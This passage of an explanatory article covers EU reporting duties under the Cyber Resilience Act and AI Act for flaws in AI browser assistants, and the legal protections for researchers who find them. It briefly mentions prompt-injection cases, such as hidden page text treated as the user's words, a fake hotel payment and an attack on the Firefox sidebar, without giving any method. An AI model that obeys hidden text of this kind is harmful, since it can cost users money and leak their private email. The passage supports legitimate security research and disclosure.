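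The law excludes cloud services designed and developed outside the manufacturer's responsibility. The same flaw could therefore count as part of the product when a browser maker runs its own model, but not when another supplier provides the model. The browser maker would still be responsible for faults in its own code, such as presenting hidden text as the user's words.

This law covers a website if it supports a function of an installed product. If the browser panel relied on the search page's assistant to answer questions, the company would struggle to argue that the page was separate. But if attackers used the flaw only on an independent search page, the company probably wouldn't have to report it under this law, even if the browser used the same model. The company might still have duties under EU data protection law if personal data leaked, or under EU rules for cloud providers.

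A vendor's bounty decision doesn't determine whether it must legally report a flaw. The law defines a vulnerability broadly, as a weakness that a cyber threat can exploit. If criminals used a flaw in an installed browser, the vendor might therefore have to report it, even if a bounty program had earlier closed it as intended behavior.

### Where the AI Act applies instead

The EU's AI Act has its own reporting duties, which don't depend on whether anyone installed the software. They apply to serious incidents but not to vulnerabilities that have caused no harm. Serious incidents include deaths, serious harm to health or property, major disruption of critical infrastructure, and breaches of EU rules that protect fundamental rights.

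Providers of high-risk AI systems, such as some hiring tools, must report serious incidents to national authorities, normally within 15 days. An ordinary browser assistant usually isn't a high-risk system. In November 2025, the Commission proposed postponing the rules for high-risk systems, so providers can't rely on the dates in the original Act.

Suppliers of the most capable general-purpose models have a separate duty to report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office without undue delay. This duty could apply to an attack through a search website that the Cyber Resilience Act doesn't cover. One traveler's payment to a fake hotel site would probably be too small a loss to count, but a large leak of private email might qualify as a breach of fundamental rights.

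Both laws can apply when the assistant is in an installed browser. The browser's maker might have to report an exploited vulnerability within 24 hours, while the model supplier assesses whether the harm counts as a serious incident. Orrick notes that the Commission may issue guidance on how the two laws interact.

### What legal protection finders have

Finders have some legal protection, but much of it depends on where they are and whose systems they test. In 2022, the US Justice Department announced that it would no longer seek criminal charges for good-faith security research under the main federal computer crime law, CyberScoop reported. That policy doesn't stop a company from suing, and it may not cover someone who tests an assistant for harmful answers, since that isn't always security research.

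HackerOne (2026) introduced safe-harbor terms for AI research in January to close this gap. Companies that adopt them agree to treat good-faith testing as authorized and not to take legal action over it. They also grant limited exemptions from their terms of service and promise to support researchers if a third party makes a claim over authorized work.

The exemptions matter because a company can punish a researcher without going to court. Klyman, Kapoor and Longpre argued in *A Safe Harbor for AI Researchers* (2024) that AI companies discourage safety research by implicitly threatening to ban people who demonstrate flaws. A researcher who loses an account can no longer test whether a repair works, which can end the project.

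HackerOne's terms cover only AI systems that the adopting company owns or controls, which seriously limits their use for shared features. ERNW's attack on the Firefox sidebar, for example, involved Mozilla's browser and Microsoft's Copilot. If only Mozilla had adopted the terms, they would not have bound Microsoft. A finder who wants to test the same attack in several products therefore has to check each company's rules, including the model supplier's if it is a separate company.

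Finders can also lose protection through their own conduct. In its terms for security research, HackerOne excludes work done for extortion and advises researchers to ask before doing anything borderline. Setting a publication date is normal, but offering to keep quiet in return for money could easily count as extortion.
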